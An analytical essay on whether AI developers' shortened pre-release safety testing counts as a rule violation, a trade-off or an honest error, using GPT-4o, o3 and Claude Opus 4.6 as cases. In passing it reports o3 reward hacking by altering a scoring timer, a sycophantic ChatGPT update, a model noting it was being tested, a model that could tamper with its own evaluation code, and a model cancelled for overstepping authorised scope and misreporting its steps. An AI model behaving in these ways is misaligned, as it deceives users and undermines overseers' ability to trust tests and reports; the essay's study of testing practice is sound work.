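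This is true of OpenAI as a whole, but it was also true of British Rail, which wrote the shunters' rule book and ran the yards with the short couplings. Nothing outside the railway made it keep both, yet nobody concludes that the shunters were free to comply. Reason traces such violations to "the deficiencies of the workplace and system", and a workplace usually belongs to the employer. If conflicts created by the employer didn't count, hardly any violations would be situational.

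The objection holds for executives but not for testers, so each level of the company has to be classified separately. Reason's account of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, illustrates the difference. The crew broke the rule by sailing, but they were short of people. Only two officers were available to supervise three widely spaced operations, and staff had earlier taken industrial action over crewing. The ship's master assumed that the doors were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. Managers could have afforded warning lights on the bridge but had turned down a request for them because of the expense. The company later fitted them to other ferries for a few hundred pounds each.

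A deadline can also affect people differently depending on their seniority in a company. Reason lists "meets a deadline" among the benefits that tempt people to break rules, alongside saving time and showing off skill. That description fits someone who will gain from an on-time launch, but for a tester who would rather have another three weeks, the deadline limits the work and brings no particular reward.

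Applied to GPT-4o, this gives different answers for different people.

| Level | What they could change | If the protocol required more testing | If it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | How to spend the week, and whether to object | Situational violation, if they knowingly left out required work | No violation |
| Safety managers | Preparation, staffing of the tests, and requests for more time | Situational violation on the loose definition; on the strict one, only if the date was beyond their control | No violation |
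| Executives | The launch date and which version to release | Optimising violation, if they knew of the requirement and set it aside for commercial gain | Trade-off, or a mistake if they wrongly thought a week was enough |

The middle row is the least certain, because job titles do not show how much power people had. Fortune (2024) describes Mira Murati as often having to settle arguments between safety-minded researchers and the commercial staff, which suggests she had a choice. But she also reportedly told the safety team that the GPT-4o date could not move, and it isn't clear whether she made that decision herself or was passing on one made above her. If it was made above her, even a chief technology officer may have been partly in the testers' position.

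Confidence in one's own ability to manage without the rules was the only personal characteristic that mattered much in the North Sea researchers' study. They suspected that managers have more of it than anyone else, though they did not measure this, and they would not be surprised to find that the people at the top make the freest choices. This is a reason to closely examine the role of whoever set the schedule before asking why the testers went along with it.

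### Whether launch dates could move

Executives can reply that competition puts them in a similar situation, since they have no more control over their rivals' release dates than testers have over the company's own. OpenAI reportedly chose its release date to get ahead of Google. A company that waits while its competitors launch may lose customers, staff and investors, and may then have less influence over how carefully the industry tests its models.

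Competitive pressure is real and satisfies the loose definition, but it would also do so for nearly every rule that a company breaks to save money or time. A factory owner who removes the guards from his machines because a competitor has lower costs is also under market pressure. If that makes his violation situational, the category no longer separates people who could hardly have complied from people who found compliance expensive. The strict definition keeps that distinction, and it suggests checking whether OpenAI's launch dates could move when its leaders thought the reason good enough. If they could, competition made delay costly but not impossible.

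OpenAI did move several release dates, reportedly including those of SearchGPT and a voice mode for ChatGPT. In a clearer case, Sam Altman announced on 11 July 2025 that OpenAI would postpone an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and modify) planned for release the following week. He said the company needed time for additional safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and that he did not know how long this would take. The model came out on 5 August as gpt-oss, about three weeks later than planned. This is nearly the opposite of what happened with GPT-4o, because the company moved the date to make room for the tests.

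Altman also explained why this model was different. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can't take them back, but if it finds a problem in a model running on its own servers, it can change or withdraw it. That is a sensible reason to be more careful about publishing weights. But someone who postpones a launch when the possible harm is irreversible, and keeps to the date when it isn't, is weighing harms against benefits, as people do when they have a choice.

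The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is weaker evidence on this point. OpenAI had scheduled the model for October, according to Mother Jones. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of what users had authorised and for telling them what work it had done. The model gave up less readily than earlier ones on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within scope. Mother Jones adds that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which steps it had and hadn't taken.

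Here OpenAI stopped a launch because of what the tests had found, not to give testers time to find out more. A company might reliably stop launches over test results and still give its testers too little time. The circumstances were also unusual, and outside pressure by then favoured caution as well as speed. OpenAI was dealing with a series of security incidents and had just apologised for its hacking of Australian government websites. Florida's attorney general had requested an injunction to stop it developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. OpenAI also already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so holding back the successor probably cost it less than it would have if the company had had nothing new to sell.

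None of these cases proves that OpenAI could have postponed the GPT-4o launch with no greater loss. Google's conference was the next day, so even a week's delay would have lost any advantage of announcing first. But the strict definition does not depend on how much a company would lose by waiting, and OpenAI's fallback plan shows that it had another option. It could have launched the earlier version, which the team had already tested, on 13 May and taken as long as it needed to test the newer one. OpenAI has not said how much worse the earlier version was or whether the tests of that version would have fully satisfied the protocol, but a version unfit to launch would have been a strange fallback.

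The situational reading is therefore persuasive for testers, if they broke a rule at all, but not for the executives who controlled the release date and the choice of version. It also becomes less persuasive with each hurried launch. Some testers reportedly had less than a week to test o3, which was released eleven months after GPT-4o. Reason describes how situational violations on the shop floor become habits once people notice that the forbidden way is also easier. A company may not have foreseen that its testers would be short of time at one launch, but if the same thing happens at the next, rushed testing is its normal practice. Any rule it then breaks to keep to its schedule is a routine violation under the safety scientists' own scheme.

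## The case that it is an honest trade-off

Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI defended the company's shorter tests as a good balance of "how fast we move and how thorough we are", as quoted in TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing sparks safety concerns* (2025). On this view, the shorter tests were a trade-off. Each extra week of testing adds some assurance but delays the release, and at some point the added assurance no longer justifies the delay.

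There are four main arguments that an extra week of testing is worth less than critics think. Automation has made testing faster, many new models differ little from models that testers have already examined, developers can catch problems after release, and testing before release cannot manage the risk by itself.

### Faster tests

The efficiency argument is plausible for any test that a computer can both run and score. If a model cheats in 1 per cent of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, a tester needs about 300 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it cheat at least once. Setting up and reading that many by hand could take weeks, but a developer with enough computers could run and score them in an afternoon.

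Testers have found rare behaviour in a short time. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) reports that METR's work on earlier checkpoints of the two models took 15 days. METR caught o3 "reward hacking", or tampering with the test to get a high score, in roughly 1 per cent of attempts. On one task, making a computation run faster, o3 successfully interfered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments, for example by altering the timer.

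Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes automation on a larger scale. Anthropic ran twenty AI auditors at once, pooled their findings, had a model propose twenty new lines of inquiry, and repeated the cycle about fifty times. Human testers would have needed far longer to run these roughly one thousand investigations. Among other things, the auditors found that Opus 4.6 reliably refused plain requests for help making illegal drugs but occasionally answered the same request in technical notation.

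But the same card shows that running tests faster does not help when a model has become too capable for them. Opus 4.6 scored so well on Anthropic's hacking tests that they could no longer track its progress. It had also roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily rule out its next danger level in AI research. The company therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher.

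Opus 4.6's outputs mentioned so often that it was being tested that Apollo Research doubted it could learn much about the model's real tendencies without substantial new experiments. Apollo expected these to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Some studies also have a built-in waiting period that more computers can't shorten. To measure how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people and asked for their opinions again a week later to see whether any change had lasted.

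The efficiency argument would be wrong if the slower procedure found serious dangers that the faster one missed. OpenAI could check by running both on the same model and publishing the results. If the faster one missed nothing serious, that would be the best evidence for the argument. Without that comparison, METR's statement that more effort would probably have raised o3's scores counts against the argument but does not refute it, because METR did not say the scores would have risen enough to change OpenAI's decision. Automation probably explains part of the fall in testing time from months to days, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

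### Small steps from tested models

Developers release new models every few months, and repeating every test each time would be wasteful if the earlier results still hold. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* gives a modest example. OpenAI did its red teaming and two persuasion studies with human participants on a nearly finished checkpoint, then made small improvements in the last stage of training. It judged that the results still held for the released model, so it didn't repeat this work, which depends on people, and ran all its other tests on the final version.

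The inference is sound if the earlier model was thoroughly tested and the abilities that matter have changed little since. But a little extra training can greatly improve one dangerous skill. Small changes also add up. If each of ten releases is 5 per cent more capable than the one before, the tenth is about 63 per cent more capable than the model that had the full set of tests.

Some new models are only slightly more capable than earlier ones. METR found that o1-preview and o1-mini did no better on its tests of autonomy and AI research than the best public model it had already evaluated. However, it could not confidently set an upper limit on their abilities, which makes them an uncertain baseline for judging the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that METR also tried GPT-4o on 86 long tasks and found no significant increase in autonomy over GPT-4. But METR did this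 after OpenAI had released the text version, so the finding cannot have been a reason for shortening the tests in May.

The argument fits o3 badly. METR found that o3 was more capable than other public models and exceeded METR's projections from earlier trends. A model that exceeds the trend needs more new testing than usual, yet some testers reportedly had o3 for less than a week. The Financial Times' sources also said that OpenAI had used extra training to draw out dangerous abilities only in older, less capable models. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini included such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires such training, and that it follows best practice and is open about what it does.

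Even checkpoints of the same model can differ. Anthropic found that some versions of Opus 4.6 did better on weapons-related tests and others on tests of hacking or autonomous work, so it cautiously counted the highest score any version achieved. When a developer reports only an earlier checkpoint's scores, readers have to trust its claim that the difference is small. OpenAI told the Financial Times that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The newsletter writer Zvi complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the card's tests were largely not run on the o1 that the public received, and that the scores were too low to be credible even for a weaker checkpoint.

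### Catching problems after release

A developer can also release a model gradually and watch what happens. OpenAI released its research tool, deep research, to Pro subscribers first. The *Deep research System Card* describes further human and automated testing for some risks before OpenAI gave the tool to more people. OpenAI also released GPT-4o in stages, with text output in May 2024 and the new voice mode later, first to a limited group.

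After release, the developer can monitor use. In a statement issued eight days after the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI (2024) described using moderation models and its own language models to look for abuse, and said it had published findings with Microsoft about misuse by state actors. Real users will also try things that no tester thought of. These are good reasons to expect a release to reveal some problems sooner than another month of testing would.

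How much this can replace earlier testing depends on whether the harm is reversible. If a model gives bad medical advice, the developer can correct it before most of the people who might have received that advice do. If it helps someone make a biological weapon, the company may discover this in its logs too late. Limiting the first release to a small group also gives only partial protection, because a determined attacker can buy a subscription. The argument is therefore strongest for frequent, minor harms and weakest for the catastrophic ones that safety frameworks mainly address.

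The developer must also be able to stop or change the wider release if the first stage reveals problems. If a company has already announced the date of the wider release, the first stage may serve more as publicity than as a test. Evidence that OpenAI or another developer has regularly stopped or changed wider releases because of what it learned in the first stage would support the argument. A record of serious harms that monitoring detected only after the damage was done would refute it.

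### What METR said about testing before release

Developers can also cite METR, which tested o3 and wrote in its report that testing a model's capabilities before deployment "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself" (quoted in The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*). If even the testers think so, a few more weeks of testing might not seem worth the delay.

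METR had given its reasons three months earlier in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), which contrasts AI models with cars and toys. Testing cars and toys before sale makes sense because the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves might steal it, employees might misuse it in secret, or it might pursue goals its developers never intended, possibly even during training. Tests in the last weeks before launch come too late to prevent any of this.

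METR therefore wants developers to forecast what a model will be able to do, and to test it before their own staff use it widely. It also asks for tighter security, closer monitoring of models inside the company, more openness about how companies make these decisions, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It comes close to the developers' position in one place, where it recommends more emphasis on such measures "instead of more pre-deployment testing".

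But a footnote to that sentence says that testing before deployment plays "a crucial role" and that METR does not think developers should stop. METR wanted additional effort to go into other safeguards alongside testing, and was not arguing for shorter tests. In the same report in which it called such testing insufficient, it complained about how little time it had with o3. METR also continued to test models before release, and its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

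METR's view can justify a shorter final test only if the developer puts the effort it saves into the other safeguards. There is some evidence that developers do this. OpenAI tested GPT-4o during training as well as just before launch, and Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Opus 4.6. A company that has followed a model closely for months has less to learn in the last two weeks before release.

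Two OpenAI employees reportedly asked for closer monitoring, which METR recommends, but didn't get it because of the release schedule. This is evidence against the trade-off view, because monitoring can't justify shorter tests if the deadline cuts into both.

### What makes a trade-off honest

A company can offer any of these arguments after the event, whether or not anybody considered them when it set the schedule. To separate a real choice from a convenient explanation, it helps to check four conditions:

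- Someone with the authority to choose otherwise made the decision.
- The company wrote down what assurance it was giving up.
- It told the people exposed to the risk.
- It could reverse the decision if it turned out to be wrong.

The authority condition excludes the tester who runs out of time, because he did not choose to give up assurance for an earlier launch. The written record guards against hindsight. A note saying "we have not repeated the biology tests on the final version, and we accept this because the changes were small" lets others check the reasoning later, and writing it may also make the decision-maker notice that the reasoning is weak.

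Disclosure matters because the developer gets much of the benefit of an early launch while other people bear part of the risk. The developer can publish how many days its testers had and which tests they left unfinished without revealing how to misuse the model.

Reversibility is a matter of degree. A developer can withdraw a model from its public service, but METR points out that somebody may still steal it, and withdrawal can't undo what people have already done with it. An irreversible decision isn't necessarily dishonest, but the company needs much stronger evidence before making it.

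These conditions are about how a company makes the choice. A company could meet all four and still choose badly.

### What the system cards disclose about time

System cards are the natural place to look for the written record and the disclosure. The cards for GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 differ a good deal in content.

| System card | What it reports about time | Limits it acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
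| GPT-4o, OpenAI, 8 August 2024 | Outside red teaming from early March to late June; a "final sweep before model launch", with no length given | Synthetic voices may not represent real users; Apollo made only a modest effort to draw out the model's abilities as an agent |
| o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI, 16 April 2025 | 15 days for METR's work | Tests after training allow outsiders to give only limited assurance |
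| Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic, February 2026 | Three working days for the UK AI Security Institute; the dates on which Apollo received checkpoints; "time pressure" on Anthropic's own staff | Apollo could not reach a conclusion; Anthropic used the model to debug its own tests |

The GPT-4o release meets the authority condition on paper, since OpenAI's leaders make the final decision on releases. The company could also have withdrawn the model, and it had a fallback version ready. OpenAI did much worse on disclosure. It published the system card almost three months after the launch, and readers would not guess from the phrase "final sweep" that the sweep took a week and that some staff objected.

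In its May 2024 statement, OpenAI promised "additional time for safety testing before major launches". It reasonably presented this as preparation for more capable models, but did not mention the squeezed schedule for GPT-4o that an OpenAI representative described in July. That information would have been more useful to people using GPT-4o in May than to people who read it in a newspaper two months later.

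The o3 card is better because it came out with the model and gives the length of METR's work. The figure agrees with OpenAI's answer in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a survey of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. OpenAI said the longest continuous access for any outside evaluator had been more than two weeks. The Decoder gives three weeks, but the company's own figure is more likely to be right. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI claimed more than three weeks for testers it declined to name, and xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing.

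However, the passage about METR in the o3 card is OpenAI's summary. It leaves out METR's complaint that the time was relatively short and mentions only in general terms that gaps in elicitation may matter. According to the survey answers, OpenAI has the final say over both its system cards and what evaluators publish from the period before release, so it can disclose the number of days without disclosing that the tester found them too few.

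Charnock and colleagues report that two outside groups had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Knowing this helps readers judge how much weight to give their findings. To meet the condition of a written record, though, a developer must also explain what the groups could not do in that time.

Anthropic comes closer to this with Opus 4.6. It published Apollo's statement that Apollo's own testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment, and the UK institute's warning that a few days of tests on a limited number of scenarios could miss rare sabotage. A company that wanted only to reassure people could have made the true but misleading statement that two outside bodies had tested the model and found nothing alarming.

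According to the card, Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that ran its own evaluations, to analyse the results and to fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic acknowledges that a model with bad intentions could in principle have tampered with the system measuring it. It adds that while timelines remain compressed, teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

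Anthropic did not think the risk was significant in this case, because models trained in its usual way are unlikely to have dangerous goals and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, since that finding may rest in part on software that Opus 4.6 had helped to repair. The UK institute's tests are a useful check because its own staff ran them. Those tests found no instances of sabotage, but they lasted only three days.

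According to the card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive decided which level of safeguards the model needed. The passage on time pressure mentions compressed "development timelines" but not who compressed them. Anthropic chooses its own launch dates. A fuller record would include evidence that someone had considered a later launch and their reasons for rejecting it.

Critics gave the company some credit for its openness but objected to the testing schedule. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that outside testers had been "given only days", which he considered too little, although he thought he would probably have supported the release after proper testing. He also quotes Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, who praised the level of detail but added that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight". In the same exchange, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches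 AI risk, argued that if the most open company gets most of the criticism, companies will learn to publish less.

### Consent and the cost of delay

If a company discloses shortened testing on the day of release, users can decide not to use the model, but people who might be harmed by someone else's use of it cannot opt out. METR makes a related complaint that developing powerful models in secret puts the public at risk "without the public's knowledge or consent". On this objection, a company has no right to trade other people's safety for speed, even if it may trade its own.

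Taken literally, the objection would rule out every release, because no developer could get everybody's agreement and even a model tested for a year exposes people to some risk without asking them. But people who cannot be asked individually could still be represented by an outside body that sets a minimum amount of testing, or by evaluators with the authority to delay a launch. Wildeford called for evaluators with "real authority" largely for this reason. A developer that alone decides how much risk others should bear, and earns money by deciding quickly, has a conflict of interest even if it is open about the decision.

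The developers' best reply is that delay also affects people who have not agreed to it, because it keeps them on the older model. GPT-4o cost half as much as its predecessor for businesses that built products on it. The new model also answered 89 per cent of one set of American medical exam questions correctly, up from 78 per cent, and did better in several African languages that earlier models had handled poorly. A new model may also be safer in some respects. When outside testers compared responses to images without knowing which model had produced them, they tended to rate o3 as safer than o1 or GPT-4o.

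This loss is real but easy to exaggerate. OpenAI cautions that exam questions do not measure how useful a model is in a clinic. A three-week delay would also have deprived users of the new model's advantages over their existing one for only three weeks. With GPT-4o the loss could have been smaller still, because users of the fallback version would have been waiting only for the improvements made after it.

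## The case that it is an error

Many of the employees who complained about the GPT-4o tests expected the model to pass them. If even these critics thought the model was probably safe, the people who approved a single week of testing may have believed that a week was enough. On the error reading, they believed this and were wrong.

On this view, shortened testing is a mistake in James Reason's terms, because the developers carried out their plan as intended but the plan was inadequate. However, believing that no harm will follow does not by itself turn a violation into a mistake. Reason points out in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* that people who commit situational violations believe this too. The distinction depends on what the person believes about the rule. A manager who knows that a protocol requires three weeks of tests, but sincerely thinks one week is safe,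 commits a violation. If he thinks one week satisfies the protocol, or if no protocol covers the case, he makes a mistake.

For GPT-4o, there is fairly good evidence that the belief was sincere, since the preparedness team had rehearsed its tests and its representative still said afterwards that a week was enough.

Showing that the belief was false is harder, because there is no public evidence that GPT-4o had a catastrophic ability that longer tests would have found. When no rule covers a task, Reason judges the decision by its outcome, though he allows that a bad outcome may be partly bad luck. The week of testing was not a mistake by that standard. But the standard is too generous for safety tests, which look for dangers that may not exist. A test too short to find a serious danger is inadequate even if the model turns out to be harmless.

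### Why the time runs out

People tend to expect a project to go as planned even when they know that most similar projects ran late, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5. Their estimates averaged only 48.6 days even when they assumed that everything would go as badly as possible, and fewer than half finished by their own worst-case date. The true overrun was larger, because the 55.5-day average leaves out four students who still had not finished two semesters later.

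In another of their studies, students thought aloud while they predicted when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 71 per cent of their thoughts concerned their plans for the work, 7 per cent concerned past projects, and only 3 per cent concerned what might go wrong. They were also more likely to blame passing circumstances for their own past delays than for their friends' delays. Managers who plan a training run the same way and dismiss the last overrun as a one-off will set the launch date too early and lose testing time when training finishes late.

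But the students who fell behind handed in their theses late, while OpenAI released GPT-4o on time after squeezing its tests into a week. The planning fallacy can explain why a company has one week left instead of four, but not why it decides one week is enough. By then the company knows time is short, as OpenAI's preparedness team did weeks before the launch. Calling the decision an error therefore also requires an explanation of why people would misjudge how much testing is enough.

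### No agreed length

One reason to think shortened testing is an error is that nobody has settled how long testing should take. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers how outside evaluators could work inside AI companies, the right duration depends on the scope of the evaluation, the evaluators' capacity, how quickly the developer's systems are changing and the pace of AI progress. The duration may be hard to choose before the evaluators understand the systems in detail. If they agree to a fixed period anyway, they are more likely to run out of time before reaching confident conclusions.

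*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers to disclose how long their safety teams had to interpret the results before release. It treats a few hours or days as a sign of haste, but it doesn't give managers a minimum either.

Comparing schedules with other companies would not help much either. Charnock and colleagues give three weeks or less as an example of a short period for outside evaluators. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), many independent organisations work with the public product or with brief early access, which has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch. A manager who gave outsiders ten days could therefore check what his competitors do and conclude that his schedule was normal.

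Without a standard for adequate testing, a developer is more likely to make an honest misjudgement, but the misjudgement is also harder to prove. A model's failure in public is often the clearest proof that its testing was inadequate.

### The update that flattered its users

The best-documented case of this kind is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

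OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes to the model's training, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

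Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who had the old one. The small group liked the new version. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who judge a model by spending time talking to it, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

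OpenAI's guidelines for the model's behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its launch process included no test for it. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good results on every formal measure against the unease of a few experienced people. It launched the update because the users in the trial had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night the company changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours, so users had the update for less than a week.

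In its post-mortem, OpenAI wrote that its automated tests had not been broad or deep enough, that the user trial had lacked the right signals, and that it should have paid closer attention to the expert testers. It had also treated personality problems less formally than other safety risks. OpenAI said that from then on such problems could block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good.

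On OpenAI's account, this is almost a textbook mistake, because the company followed its review process and the process was inadequate. The people who made the decision resemble the operator who ignored the high-level alarms because he was sure the tank could not be full yet. They also trusted a trial that asked users what they liked, and a flattering model does well in such a trial because people often like flattery. Another month of the same trial might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

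Neither OpenAI nor the most thorough press investigation mentions a launch deadline or a shortened testing period for this update. The case shows that a developer can sincerely rely on inadequate tests, but not that deadlines cause this. More time would have helped if OpenAI had used it to investigate the testers' unease, for example by building a test for sycophancy. OpenAI described its choice as launching the update or withholding it, but it could also have postponed the decision.

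That New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company overrode a specific warning and not just a vague feeling, which makes it harder to call the release an error.

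Four employees also said that users of the new version were more likely to come back every day. Return rates had become an important measure for the product team, so the launch may have been a trade-off in which the company accepted a worse personality in exchange for more use. But a manager could have sincerely taken the higher return rate as evidence of quality. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the reporters that the company tracks whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

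OpenAI's choice of which version to restore is harder to call a mistake. It went back to a late-March version that was also sycophantic, and Sam Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had the same fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. By then it knew about the problem and accepted some of it to keep those gains, which makes this a trade-off.

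Eight American state attorneys general offered a harsher interpretation when they sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states cite the sycophancy of some of OpenAI's models as evidence that the company was manipulating users to increase engagement. They also allege that it rushed from one release to the next with insufficient safety testing. If OpenAI wanted its models to flatter users for that purpose, launching the April update was not an error. These remain allegations, and the update's quick withdrawal counts somewhat against them, though by then loud user complaints had made it hard to keep.

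### Whether the error stops

People who make an honest mistake do not want the result, so they should stop once somebody points it out. After GPT-4o, OpenAI promised more time for testing, yet by April 2025 people were complaining that some testers of o3 had less than a week. This counts against calling the short testing an error, because anyone who approved the o3 schedule could have known from the previous year's dispute that some staff thought a week was too short.

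OpenAI replies that better tools had made its later tests more efficient. If so, a week of testing in 2025 could cover more than a week in 2024, and the company did not repeat its earlier mistake. OpenAI may also have sincerely overrated the new tools, which would be a different mistake. The sycophancy update, launched two weeks after the complaints about o3 became public, is modest evidence that it did. The update showed that a faulty model could do well on OpenAI's automated tests, although those tests covered usefulness and behaviour, not catastrophic dangers.

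Repetition is also weaker evidence of bad faith than it appears, because the planning fallacy can persist after correction. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and asked them to predict when they would finish it.

| What students did before predicting | Average underestimate | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 1.3 days | 29% |
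| Recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished | 1.0 day | 38% |
| Recalled this and worked out what it implied for the new assignment | 0.1 day | 60% |

Students who only remembered that they usually finished just before the deadline were still too optimistic. The bias disappeared only when they also had to apply that memory to the current task. Even then, their individual predictions were no more accurate and were as likely to be too late as too early. Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, likewise found in two studies with 322 participants that people who knew they tended to finish late did not make less optimistic predictions.

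A company could therefore sincerely promise more time and then plan its next launch just as optimistically. OpenAI promised "additional time" without saying how many days, so its managers could remember the promise without working out what it meant for any particular schedule. But this explains only how the company might run short of time again. Releasing the model anyway is a separate decision, and the second time, the company has already been warned.

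People are also more likely to correct a mistake when they can see its effects. The flattering update failed in front of a huge audience, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI took much longer to deal with the subtler harm. It retired GPT-4o only in February 2026, after officials had said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. If a short test misses a rare dangerous ability, there may be no visible failure for years, and every uneventful launch makes short tests seem safer. Reason suspects that the crews at Chernobyl and Zeebrugge had learned a similar lesson because they had broken rules before without causing harm.

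The recurring complaints prove that OpenAI had been told its tests were inadequate, but not that it knew they were. If OpenAI sincerely disagreed, it had good reason to check, yet it has not published a comparison of the old and new procedures.

### Beliefs that follow the deadline

A fixed launch date can strongly influence even a sincere belief that short tests are enough. It gives everyone on a project a reason to want them to be enough, which can lead to motivated reasoning, or reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true.

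The computer assignment shows how a deadline can influence people's judgement without their mentioning it. Buehler and colleagues randomly gave half the students one week to do an hour of work and the other half two weeks. Those with one week predicted that they would finish in 3.9 days, and those with two weeks predicted 7.9 days. When the students wrote down what they had been thinking, only 4.1 per cent mentioned the deadline.

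The students with the earlier deadline did finish sooner, in 4.3 days against 9.1, so much of the difference between the predictions was accurate, and the students were not necessarily deceiving themselves. A launch date can likewise make testers start sooner and work faster. But it cannot reduce the number of dangerous things a model might do, so it does not make a belief that less testing is needed come true in the same way.

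An executive with a launch on 13 May might start asking whether the team can finish the tests by then instead of how long the tests should take. The preparedness representative's remarks about GPT-4o, in the Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, are consistent with this. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, but also that this was "just not the best way to do it". He may have sincerely believed both, because finishing a list of tests is a lower standard than testing well.

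The same pressure can affect how people read a rule. OpenAI's protocol called for human evaluators and outside auditors if the risks were high enough, and somebody had to decide what "high enough" meant. People who need to launch on Monday have a reason to judge the risks low and conclude that the protocol requires nothing more. They then believe they have complied, so in their own view they have at worst made a mistake. But they may believe this only because they avoided finding out what the rule required, and Reason's distinction between errors and violations does not settle how to classify such a case.

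People with no stake in the deadline can also misjudge how long work will take. When Buehler and colleagues asked other students to predict when some of the participants would finish the assignment, they guessed 8.5 days on average. The participants themselves had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, so the observers' error was slightly larger and in the opposite direction. An outside evaluator who calls a week too short could similarly be overestimating the time needed, though evaluators know the work far better than those observers did.

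The best evidence would be the testers' estimate of how much time they needed, written before anyone chose a launch date. If they asked for four weeks in January and accepted one week in May, with no better tools and no new information about the model, they had probably changed their minds because of the deadline.

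## Which rules applied, and whether short testing broke them

OpenAI's week of testing was a violation only if some rule required more, whatever its managers believed. When GPT-4o came out in May 2024, no law in the United States or Europe specified how long developers had to test a model. The rules were promises companies had made to governments or written for themselves, and none set a minimum number of days. A European code of practice published in July 2025 was the first to give a figure.

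| Document | In effect from | What developers had to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Test internally and externally before release | None |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023, rewritten October 2024 | Test whether a model is near the next danger level | A maximum gap between rounds of tests |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Score every frontier model for danger | None in days |
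| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Assess severe risks before release | None |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, second version | April 2025 | Test every model it covers and review the results | None in days |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Evaluate severe risks, usually with outside testers | 20 business days, as an example |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | None |

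### Promises without a number of days

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release". OpenAI kept this promise with GPT-4o, because outside red teamers tested versions of it for about ten weeks before launch. But a developer that gave one outside expert a single afternoon could also have claimed to keep it. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, so a company could argue that a modest upgrade fell outside them.

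OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, adopted in December 2023, was more demanding. OpenAI promised to evaluate all its frontier models, including "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The company could release only models whose danger score, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. It therefore needed a score before each launch, but the framework let OpenAI decide how long testers spent producing one. Outside auditors were to check the scores, at intervals that OpenAI would also choose.

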